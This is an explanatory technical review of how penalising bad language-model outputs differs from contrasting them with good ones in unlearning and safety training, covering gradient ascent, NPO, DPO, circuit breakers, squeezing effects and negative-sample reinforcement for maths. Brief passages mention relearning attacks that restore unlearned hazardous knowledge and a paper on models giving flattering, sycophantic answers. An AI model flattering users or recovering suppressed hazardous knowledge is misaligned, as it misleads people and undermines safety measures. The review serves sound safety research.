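# Training against bad outputs versus contrasting them with good ones: effects on capability, representations and unseen harms

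## What is the difference between penalising bad outputs and contrasting them with good ones?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, some of it harmful, private or false, and they can reproduce what they learned. Training a new model without the offending text usually costs too much, so developers use examples to correct the existing one. The easiest examples to get are bad answers that users reported or that testers provoked on purpose (red teaming). Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, argued that these cost far less than good answers, which people often have to write by hand. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*.

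A developer can use bad examples in training in two ways, which can produce different models from the same bad answers. A *negative-only objective* is a training loss that pushes the model away from given outputs or internal states without supplying a replacement. A *paired objective* uses a bad example and a good one together and acts on the difference between them. Negative-only training appears mostly in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Paired training developed in preference optimisation, where the data are judgments that one answer is better than another.

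### From hidden state to token probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, divide the machinery into two parts. A neural network turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. A matrix then turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and they can take any value. The *softmax* function converts them into probabilities:

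pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because the probabilities must add up to one, no token can lose probability without others gaining it. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first logit falls to 0, the probabilities become about 21%, 58% and 21%. The probabilities of the second and third tokens more than double, although their logits do not change.

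The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is tiny for any long answer, so researchers work with its logarithm. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance, has a log-probability of about −69.

Training needs a *loss*, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the trainer wants. In ordinary training, the loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats these steps on a small, chosen dataset, starting from a trained model.

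A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a gradient step computed on one harmful question also shifts the logits for questions about cooking or algebra.

### One harmful request, with one answer or two

Suppose a user asks a model without safety training how to hurt people. Yao and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which tokens like "Gun" or "Poison" are likely to follow the prompt. The model gives a harmful answer, and the developer keeps a copy. The developer may have only that answer, or may also have a good refusal to the same request, such as "I can't help with that."

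When a model is trained only against a bad answer, the loss falls as that answer becomes less likely, and it falls by the same amount whether the freed probability goes to a refusal, a blank, gibberish or a different harmful answer. Yao and colleagues count every non-harmful output as a success, including nonsense, because they have no information about what a good answer looks like. In one of their runs on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the answers to harmful prompts consisted of whitespace after about 1,000 batches of training. More generally, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, describe the standard negative loss as having no lower bound and specifying no target.

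Training on a good and a bad answer together teaches the model to prefer one over the other. Razin and colleagues give a general loss that covers several related paired methods, including the best known, direct preference optimization (DPO). This loss depends on the log-probabilities of the good and bad answers only through their difference. It therefore favours raising the good answer's log-probability relative to the bad one's, without specifying an absolute level for either.

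Suppose the refusal starts at a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer at −15, a gap of −5. Training might move them to −10 and −45, as the developer hoped, or to −25 and −60. The gap is +35 and the loss is identical in both cases, but in the second the refusal is about 150 times less likely than before training. The probability that the two answers lost has gone to some other answer that appears nowhere in the data. So a pair constrains the model more than a lone bad example does, but it doesn't determine whether the refusal becomes more likely or where the lost probability goes.

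A paired objective also pushes the model away from bad answers. Wang and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of the good answer and a part that lowers the probability of the bad one. The comparison is therefore between only pushing away from a bad answer and also pulling towards a known alternative. A developer with a good refusal could instead train on the refusal and ignore the bad answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which belongs to neither category, though methods in either category often include it as an extra term.

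### Reference model, forget set and retain set

The *forget set* holds the examples to suppress, and the *retain set* holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In the running example, harmful requests with their harmful answers form the forget set, and ordinary conversations could form the retain set.

The terms "forget set" and "retain set" come from a stricter problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the forget set as part of the original training data and the retain set as the rest. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Safety work relaxes this definition. For Yao and colleagues, the bad examples need not come from the training data, since they stand for a general concept such as harmfulness. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove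 hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, and measured success with multiple-choice questions kept out of training. Their forget set for biology was a collection of research papers, and their retain set was Wikitext, a general corpus.

The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The losses in DPO and negative preference optimization (NPO) contain the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability under the reference model. Any long answer has a low probability, but the ratio shows whether training has raised or lowered that probability. The reference model can also supply the behaviour that training should preserve.

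That second use leads to the *retain loss*. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the usual unlearning problem as the minimisation of

forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets how much weight preservation receives. The simplest retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Another is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the current model and the reference model on retain-set text. KL divergence is the tighter leash, because it ties down the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those that the text does not contain. Yao and colleagues found that prediction loss on normal data preserved normal behaviour poorly and that KL divergence worked best. Methods that act on internal activations usually penalise the distance between current and original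 activations instead.

### Where the methods act

Methods differ in the examples they use and in what they act on. Some losses use output probabilities, while others use *activations*, the numbers that the network's intermediate layers produce as it processes text. A few methods do arithmetic directly on the weights.

| Method | Examples | Acts on | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | Bad only | Output probabilities | Penalises chosen tokens in proportion to how likely they still are, beside ordinary training |
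| Gradient ascent (GA) | Bad only | Output probabilities | Raises the prediction loss on the bad answer, without limit |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Bad only | Output probabilities | Gradient ascent that weakens as the bad answer becomes unlikely |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Good and bad | Output probabilities | Widens the log-probability gap between a good and a bad answer |
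| Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | Bad only | Activations | Trains the model to send activations on bad text to a random vector |
| Circuit breakers | Bad only | Activations | Trains activations on harmful text to lie at right angles to the original ones |
| Steering vector | Good and bad | Activations | Adds the average good-minus-bad difference while the model runs |
| Weight difference, one-sided | Bad only | Weights | Fine-tunes a copy on bad text, then subtracts the change |
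| Weight difference, paired | Good and bad | Weights | Fine-tunes one copy on good answers and one on bad, then applies the difference |

RMU and circuit breakers change the weights, like any fine-tuning, but their losses are computed on activations. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) computes one from many pairs of prompts with opposite answers and adds it to one layer's activations during generation. For the running case, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) computes the vector by subtracting the activations on the harmful answer from those on the refusal.

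Weight differences appear twice because researchers build them in two ways. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights, using no good examples. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses as a baseline the difference in weights between two copies of a model, one fine-tuned to refuse and the other to comply.

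RMU does not quite fit its row, because it does have a target, though an arbitrary one that doesn't represent a good answer. Fan and colleagues trace RMU to the WMDP paper, where Li and colleagues also describe a related contrastive method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT takes its direction from the difference between activations on "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and on "You are an expert at" it. It therefore uses a contrasting pair, even though it looks like a method that uses only bad examples.

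Papers group these methods differently. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) groups GA, NPO and DPO together because all three lower the likelihood of forget-set answers. Fan and colleagues separate DPO from GA and NPO because, in unlearning, DPO usually takes a refusal as the good answer. Separating them is more useful for understanding what a good example adds.

### The pure case is rare

"Bad only" in the table describes the forget loss, which is seldom the only loss used in training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood penalty as an addition to ordinary training, so their token-level updates also raise the probability of the correct next token. Yao and colleagues' full method combines three losses: gradient ascent on the harmful answer, a loss that trains the model to answer harmful prompts with irrelevant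 but harmless text, and a KL term on normal prompts.

Circuit breakers are an even clearer case. The loss on harmful text uses no good answers, but the training run includes them through the retain set. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) filled this set with ordinary conversations and a dataset on exaggerated refusal. For Llama-3, which already refused many harmful requests, they also added examples of refusals.

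In Fan and colleagues' benchmark of twelve methods, λ ranges from 1 to 5, so the scores listed under "NPO" are for NPO with a retain loss. Some variants of DPO, a paired method, also add a supervised term on the good answer, but the original DPO has no retain set and relies on the reference model to limit drift. If NPO with a retain loss keeps more capability than plain DPO, the retain loss may be the reason. A fair test of the objectives would use the same added terms, data and training strength for both.

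### Three outcomes to compare

The first risk is a loss of general capability. A model that outputs only whitespace passes every test for harmful content, so a low harm score alone can't show whether a model is safer or broken. Ilharco and colleagues ran gradient ascent on GPT-2 Large and reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to zero. But its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts that text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Subtracting a weight difference instead left 0.8% of outputs toxic and perplexity at 16.9. Neither method used good examples, so pairing bad outputs with good ones can't explain the difference in results.

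Changes in internal representations matter because a model can stop giving an answer while still retaining the knowledge behind it. Researchers look for this knowledge with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of their hazardous-knowledge questions and tested them on the other half. After CUT, the probes did only slightly better than chance. An adversarial prompt or further fine-tuning may bring back any knowledge that survives, which is a serious concern for anyone who releases a model's weights. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set for 100 steps and found that the unlearning weakened.

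*Unseen harms* are harmful requests or topics that were absent from the training examples. No collection of bad answers is complete, so a method that suppresses only the requests it was trained on offers little protection. Unseen harms differ from unseen attacks, which are new tricks for extracting a familiar harm. Zou and colleagues report strong results against unseen attacks, but a model that resists every new trick on a familiar topic could still fail on a new topic. The effects of training can also spread too far. A model trained to refuse can show *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Unlearning can remove neighbouring knowledge, as when CUT also removed introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

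## How do unlikelihood, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization lower a probability?

For a given bad token, unlikelihood training, gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) all push a model's weights in the same direction, but with different strengths, especially once the token has become unlikely. GA then continues to push at full strength, while the push from the other two fades.

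### Three losses, one direction

Suppose a model gives a bad token probability p, and the reference model gives it p_ref. For this one token, the losses and their gradients are:

| Method | Loss | Gradient, as a multiple of GA's |
|---|---|---|
| GA | log p | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | p / (1 − p) |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + r), where r = (p / p_ref)^β | 2r / (1 + r) |

The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly NPO responds to a change in p.

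The last column follows from the chain rule. GA's gradient is the gradient of log p. The unlikelihood loss changes by 1/(1 − p) per unit of change in p, and p changes by p per unit of change in log p, which gives p/(1 − p). For NPO, r changes by βr per unit of change in log p. This β cancels the one in 2/β, leaving 2r/(1 + r). Zhang and colleagues derived this weight when they introduced NPO, and p/(1 − p) appears in Welleck and colleagues' gradient analysis.

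The methods also weight the tokens of a longer answer differently. GA adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so each has a weight of 1. Unlikelihood gives each penalised token its own weight. NPO computes one weight from the whole answer and applies it to every token, so a filler word such as "the" has the same weight as the word that makes the answer harmful.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

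Suppose a bad token has probability 0.6, a good token has 0.3 and a third token has 0.1, and training changes the logits directly with a step size of 1. *CE-U* (2025) gives the gradient of log p, where p is the bad token's probability, with respect to each logit. It is 1 − p for the bad token and minus the token's own probability for each of the others. A gradient ascent step subtracts this gradient, so the bad token's logit falls by 0.4, while the good token's rises by 0.3 and the third token's by 0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

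Unlikelihood has a weight of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so each logit change is 1.5 times as large as under GA: −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15. The probabilities become about 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13. NPO's first step is the same as GA's because training starts from the reference model, where r is 1 and the weight is therefore 1 for any β. The good token gains more than the third only because it was already more likely.

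The methods separate as the bad token becomes rare:

| Method | Weight at p = 0.6 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Log-probability of the bad token after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | 1 | about −2,000 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5 | 0.01 | about −8 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 | about −60 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.03 | about −9 |

The last column is a rough estimate in which the three logits move freely. At −8, the bad token appears once in a few thousand samples. At −60 it practically never appears, so the rest of GA's descent to −2,000 changes the model without making the bad token noticeably rarer.

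With β = 0.1, NPO's weight halves once the probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of about 59,000. If the answer is a single token, this makes NPO almost as persistent as GA. In a 100-token answer, though, the weight halves when each token has lost only about a tenth of its probability, so the push weakens quite early.

GA and unlikelihood also differ when the model is confident in a bad token. The push on the token's own logit is the weight times 1 − p, which is 1 − p for GA and p for unlikelihood. If the model is 99% sure of a bad token, a GA step lowers its logit by 0.01 and an unlikelihood step lowers it by 0.99. At a probability of 1%, the two figures are reversed. *CE-U* criticises GA for making the weakest correction where the model is most confident. NPO begins with the same small step as GA.

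### Why gradient ascent never stops

The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound. Cutting a probability p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting p from one in a billion to one in ten billion. The unlikelihood and negative preference optimization (NPO) losses can't fall below zero. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the unlikelihood loss by only 0.009.

Ordinary training slows down as the model's predictions improve, because the gradient shrinks. GA's gradient stays large even when the bad token's probability is near zero. At that point, each further step in the three-token example lowers the bad token's logit by nearly 1 and raises the other two by nearly 1 in total.

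*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of stacked layers. If the loss on the forget set grows without limit, so do the logits. Then either the last layer's weights grow without limit, or the activations entering that layer are unbounded and its gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The theorem gives no rate and covers only GA. In the paper's experiments on language models, weights grew excessively even when a retain loss was used alongside GA. This growth was mostly in the feedforward layers and much less in the attention layers.

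Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same problem differently. They write GA's gradient as the gradient of p, divided by p, and attribute the problem to the division, which puts more and more emphasis on tokens the model has already unlearned. This is equivalent to a constant weight of 1 on the gradient of log p. They also found that GA could remove more than it damaged if the unlearning stayed within limits. A developer could stop GA before it passes those limits, but Zhang and colleagues report that the right moment to stop varies from case to case without a clear pattern.

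A retain loss counteracts gradient ascent, but it may be too weak. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that gradient ascent produces gibberish even with a retain loss. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives a condition under which ascent on the forget set overpowers descent on the retain set. The outcome depends on how strongly the two sets interact, their relative sizes and the batch size.

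### How far the weights drift

Zhang and colleagues proved how much a fading weight can matter in a much simpler model, logistic regression. This is a classifier with two classes. It computes a score as a weighted sum of the input's numbers and turns the score into a probability. Training runs plain gradient descent with step size η on n forget examples, with no retain set. The theorem assumes that:

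- there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and the inputs are linearly independent;
- the starting weights have bounded length, and the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive bounds;
- the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by n;
- for NPO, η is at most 1.

Distance here means how far the scores on the forget examples have moved from their starting values, taken together as one length. After t steps this distance is proportional, up to constants, to

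GA: ηt / √n

NPO: √n × log(1 + cηt / n)

where c is a constant that does not depend on t or n. The distance grows linearly with the number of steps under GA and logarithmically under NPO. To drift as far as GA does, NPO needs exponentially more steps.

The proof tracks the update from a single example. Under GA, this update is proportional to 1 − p, which grows as p falls, so every step moves the example's score by at least a fixed amount. Because the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, the others can cancel at most half of that. Under NPO, the update is also multiplied by a weight that shrinks roughly like exp(−βb), where b is the distance the score has already moved. That distance therefore grows logarithmically, as (1/β) log(1 + cηt/n). NPO also never stops moving the score, but the movement becomes very slow.

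NPO turns into GA as β approaches zero. For any p above zero, (p/p_ref)^β then approaches 1, so the weight approaches 1 and the NPO gradient approaches GA's. The losses also agree in the limit, apart from terms that do not depend on the parameters being trained. These limits hold for one fixed state of the model at a time. With any β above zero, a long enough run would still lower probabilities so far that the weight shrinks toward zero. But at β = 0.01, a single token would have to become about 10⁴⁸ times less likely before the weight halved, and no realistic run gets that far.

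None of this proves that NPO is safe for a large network. In logistic regression the gradient of log p has a bounded size, but in a deep network it can grow, so a small weight does not guarantee a small update. Forget examples in real text share words and sentence patterns, so they are unlikely to be nearly at right angles. Zhang and colleagues also trained their language models with a different optimiser, AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients and so can partly undo a weight that shrinks on all examples at once. The distance that the scores move does not directly measure lost capability.

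The experiments agree with the theorem. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set grew sharply under GA but levelled off under NPO after several epochs, or passes through the data. In a synthetic classification task where all three methods used the same retain loss, GA still diverged, while NPO and DPO stayed stable. DPO's "preferred" labels were random, which suggests that the stability came from the bounded losses rather than from informative good examples.

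### From repetition to unlearning

Unlikelihood training began as a way to reduce dull, repetitive text. Welleck and colleagues found that when their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the fixed-length word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their token-level version penalises tokens that have already appeared in the preceding text, except the correct next one, so it needs no labels for bad text. A second version lets the model write a continuation and penalises the repeated sequences in it. Fewer than 1,500 updates with this version cut repetition substantially. In the same year, He and Glass used a related method, negative training, to reduce generic and malicious replies in dialogue.

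*The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs et al., 2022) trains models against toxic and contradictory replies. For each bad token, the method samples an alternative from the model's other likely predictions and raises the alternative's logit relative to the bad token's. The loss is log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁻ is the bad token's logit and s⁺ is the alternative's. This paired loss needs only bad examples, because the model supplies the alternative. No person checks the alternative, so it may also be bad.

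GA came to language models from machine unlearning, through work by Jang and colleagues in 2022 and Yao and colleagues in 2023. Training had lowered the prediction loss on the unwanted text, so raising that loss was expected to roughly reverse the training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, rejects this reasoning because the result of training a large network depends on the path training took, and a few local steps that raise the loss do not retrace that path.

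In 2024, Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from the DPO loss. They treated each forget example as a rejected response and dropped the preferred response because unlearning data rarely contain one. NPO keeps DPO's comparison with the reference model, which produces the fading weight.

Wang and colleagues then tried a simpler repair called weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's gradient by p^α. When α = 1 and p is small, this weight is almost the same as unlikelihood's p/(1 − p), so the 2025 unlearning method is close to the 2019 repetition penalty. They used much larger values of α in their experiments, between 5 and 7. At α = 5, a token with probability 0.6 has a weight of 0.08, so nearly all of the update comes from tokens that the model is almost certain of. They also applied NPO's ratio to each token instead of the whole answer. This removed the targeted text more effectively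 than the original NPO in most of their tests and preserved more of the rest.

### The case against the reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argued that comparison with the reference model makes NPO give too much weight to the wrong examples. NPO gives an answer less weight the further its probability has fallen below the reference model's, but this is a poor measure of how much further it needs to fall. With β = 1, an answer whose probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.01 has a weight of 0.02, while one that has dropped from 0.05 to 0.01 has a weight of 0.33, though the two are now equally unlikely. The first was strongly memorised, and in their view it needs more effort to unlearn.

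They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Its forget quality score measures how closely an unlearned model resembles one never trained on the deleted authors, with 1 being the best score. NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. For strongly memorised answers, the score could fall almost to zero.

They also object that NPO's weights are all close to 1 at the start of training, so it behaves like GA when the model has the most general ability to lose. This is true by construction at the first step. Fan and colleagues found that most weights were still near 1 during the first epoch, and that the model's general performance dropped early.

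Deleting p_ref from the weight would not help, because the weight would then be constant and the method would be GA again. Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Fan and colleagues also allow an extra margin inside σ but normally set it to zero. If q is the geometric average of the token probabilities, the weight on GA's gradient is

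2q^β / (1 + q^β) × 1/|y|

*LACUNA* (2026) points out that this weight depends on the answer's current probability, and no longer on the ratio of that probability to the original model's. Dividing by |y| offsets another bias. GA and NPO add up the gradients of all the tokens, so long answers can dominate training. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) gives this problem as the motivation for SimNPO.

Short and long answers in TOFU may differ in more than length, so comparing the two halves can't establish the cause. Fan and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-2 on artificial sequences of ten states. One group to be forgotten had 20 steps per sequence and another had 5. To forget the short sequences as well as a retrained model would, NPO had to disturb the retained sequences more than SimNPO did. When they varied memorisation instead, by leaving one group out of the original training, NPO again treated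 the two groups less evenly than SimNPO. These tests support the claim that NPO spreads its effort unevenly, though in a setting far simpler than language. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) likewise notes that the size of NPO's updates can vary with an answer's length and its likelihood under the original model.

### Successors since late 2025

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, see NPO's lack of a positive signal as its main weakness. Their method, DiPO, compares whole next-token distributions instead of answers. At each position it takes the logits of the model's most confident predictions, for example the top 5%. Adding a multiple of these logits to the original ones produces a distribution that strengthens the memory, and subtracting the same multiple produces one that weakens the memory. Training moves the model towards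 the second distribution and away from the first. Like the Cringe loss, DiPO makes its own pairs and needs no written good answer. But it suppresses all the model's most confident predictions, including tokens that don't carry the unwanted information. Qin and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the vocabulary is so large that suppressing a few harmless tokens rarely promotes a bad one.

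Other successors change how strongly training lowers each token's probability. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains a scorer to estimate how much each token matters for forgetting, then uses the scores to weight tokens in NPO or SimNPO without changing the answer's total weight. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that SimNPO's gradient behaved abnormally at the start of flattering answers. A model could lower the loss by dropping its opening pleasantries while keeping the flattery that followed. To fix this, the paper proposes giving each position in the answer its own weight.

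*BLADE* (2026) raises the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions on the forget set instead of lowering the bad token's log-probability. Beyond a set cap on uncertainty, the gradient is exactly zero, so the push stops. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, and negative preference optimization only approaches one.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, argue that losses whose push fades can stop too soon. They measured the gap in log-probability between the correct token of a forgotten answer and its strongest rival, at the position where the model was least certain. Across fourteen unlearning methods and three sizes of Llama 3 model, the gap stayed higher than in a model trained without the forget set in 41 of 42 cases, and the one exception had lost its general ability. For NPO and similar losses, they explain that once the push on a forgotten token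 fades, the retain loss determines where the token's probability settles. Several methods without a fading push stopped in the same range, so fading can't be the whole explanation.

The remaining gap matters because it predicts how easily forgotten material comes back. After fine-tuning on twenty forget examples, the models recovered much of the rest of the forget set. Yin and colleagues added a loss that shrinks the gap until it matches that of the model trained without that data, and weakens once the gap is smaller. In their main test, overlap with the original answers after the attack fell from 0.41 to 0.18 on average. General usefulness on the same benchmark also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11 when they used one evaluator throughout.

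## What does a model do instead when it is told only what to avoid?

The model mostly produces whichever output, other than the penalised one, was most likely before training, because its own probabilities determine how the alternatives rank. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the resulting shift in probability the *squeezing effect*.

### The squeezing effect, step by step

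As in the earlier three-token example, a gradient ascent step on a bad token raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. With step size η, softmax multiplies each alternative's probability pᵢ by exp(ηpᵢ), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The most likely alternative has the largest multiplier, so its probability increases relative to all the others.

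After the rescaling, some alternatives can end up lower than they started. For a small step, an alternative gains only if its probability is above

Σⱼ pⱼ² − p_bad(1 − p_bad)

where the sum runs over all the alternatives. If the bad token is likely, this threshold is low or even negative, and most or all of the alternatives gain. If the bad token is already rare and one alternative dominates, only the dominant one gains.

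Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and the last is the bad one. One step with η = 1 cuts the bad token from 5% to about 1%. The top token rises from 70% to 82%, while the other two fall to 14% and 3%. Only 4 of the 12 points gained by the top token came from the bad token, and the other 8 came from the two tokens that the step was not meant to suppress.

Ren and Sutherland proved for logistic regression that training against a bad output lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. They describe the effects on other outputs as trends. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, especially when the distribution is peaked or the bad output is already rare. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), offers the intuition that a model can make a token less likely by enlarging the softmax denominator,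 which it does most efficiently by raising the largest logit.

They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. Nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, even the preferred ones. They also recorded the model's most likely next token at each position along the preferred answer. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. DPO also pushes good answers up, so this does not test negative-only training in isolation, but probability did shift toward the most likely tokens, as expected from the squeezing effect. Those tokens need not form a good answer, and they suggest that this is why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases endlessly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the same effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives",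 rejected answers that the model already separates well from the preferred ones.

### When the runner-up is a refusal, and when it is not

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a harmful request, and training penalises the likeliest. If the logits move freely and η is 1, five steps of gradient ascent have this effect:

| Answer | Before | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised harmful answer | 50% | 0.05% |
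| Runner-up | 40% | 99% |
| Third answer | 10% | 0.9% |

In a model that has already had some safety training, the runner-up might be a refusal and the third answer another harmful one. The total chance of a harmful answer then falls from 60% to about 1%. In a model without that training, the runner-up might be the other harmful answer and the third a refusal. Training on the same bad example with the same loss then raises the total chance of a harmful answer from 90% to 99% and lowers the chance of a refusal from 10% to below 1%, although nobody penalised the refusal.

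With unlikelihood training or NPO, a run of the same length would squeeze less, but their fading push doesn't change which answer wins.

### Unlikelihood training and irrelevant tokens

Researchers noticed a related problem before the squeezing effect had a name. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, analysed token-level unlikelihood training, the repetition penalty that Welleck and colleagues had introduced. They divided the vocabulary into the correct next token, the wrongly repeated tokens and all the others, which they called irrelevant. For an irrelevant token i, a step of size 1 raises the logit by

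pᵢ × Σ_b p_b / (1 − p_b)

where the sum runs over the penalised tokens b. Nothing in this expression depends on whether token i fits the sentence. A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, but the loss does nothing to stop an irrelevant token from gaining.

The penalty can even raise the logit of a token that it targets. When training penalises several tokens at once, the penalty on each one also pushes up the others, because they are alternatives to it. If one penalised token has a probability of 60% and another has 10%, the penalty on the first pushes the second's logit up 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as hard as the second's own penalty pushes it down, so the second's logit rises.

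To reduce repetition, Jiang and colleagues used a paired loss that compares the logits of the repeated tokens with the logit of the correct one. Its gradient is exactly zero for irrelevant tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and generated text by always picking the most likely next token. Repeats made up 51% of four-token sequences after ordinary fine-tuning, 34% after token-level unlikelihood and 0.8% with the paired loss, compared with 1.1% in human text. However, the paired loss had worse perplexity on 50-token passages, at 64 compared with 27 for unlikelihood, although the two were almost equal on 512-token passages.

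Unlikelihood training was also more sensitive to the learning rate. When Jiang and colleagues added the sequence-level penalty at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, passages about fish and Chinese poets broke down into strings of stray words such as "blind" and "chin".

### Learning mathematics from mistakes alone

The best evidence for negative-only training comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final result, and training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. They tested each half of this training separately, using only the correct answers (*positive sample reinforcement*) or only the wrong ones (*negative sample reinforcement*).

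They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. For comparison, they used two standard algorithms that train on both correct and incorrect answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) scores each answer relative to the prediction of a second trained network, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores it relative to the other answers sampled for the same problem.

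The main measure was *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researchers sampled n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random are all wrong. If 8 of 256 answers are correct, Pass@1 is 3% and Pass@16 is about 41%. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is. At high k, a model scores well if it can still find a correct answer occasionally, which requires varied attempts.

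For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores in percent on the MATH test set and two sets of competition problems were:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
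| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Penalising wrong answers alone gave most of the single-attempt gain that PPO and GRPO gave. It also matched or beat the base model on Pass@k for every k from 1 to 256. Rewarding correct answers alone raised Pass@1 but left the model worse than the base model at k = 256 on all three tests. On MATH it was already behind at k = 4. The AIME figures at high k are less reliable than the MATH results, which rest on many more problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

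The contrast was sharper in the second model, Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 93.9% from GRPO and the 94.5% the model reaches with long reasoning switched on. Training on correct answers did not improve the model, and it lowered Pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

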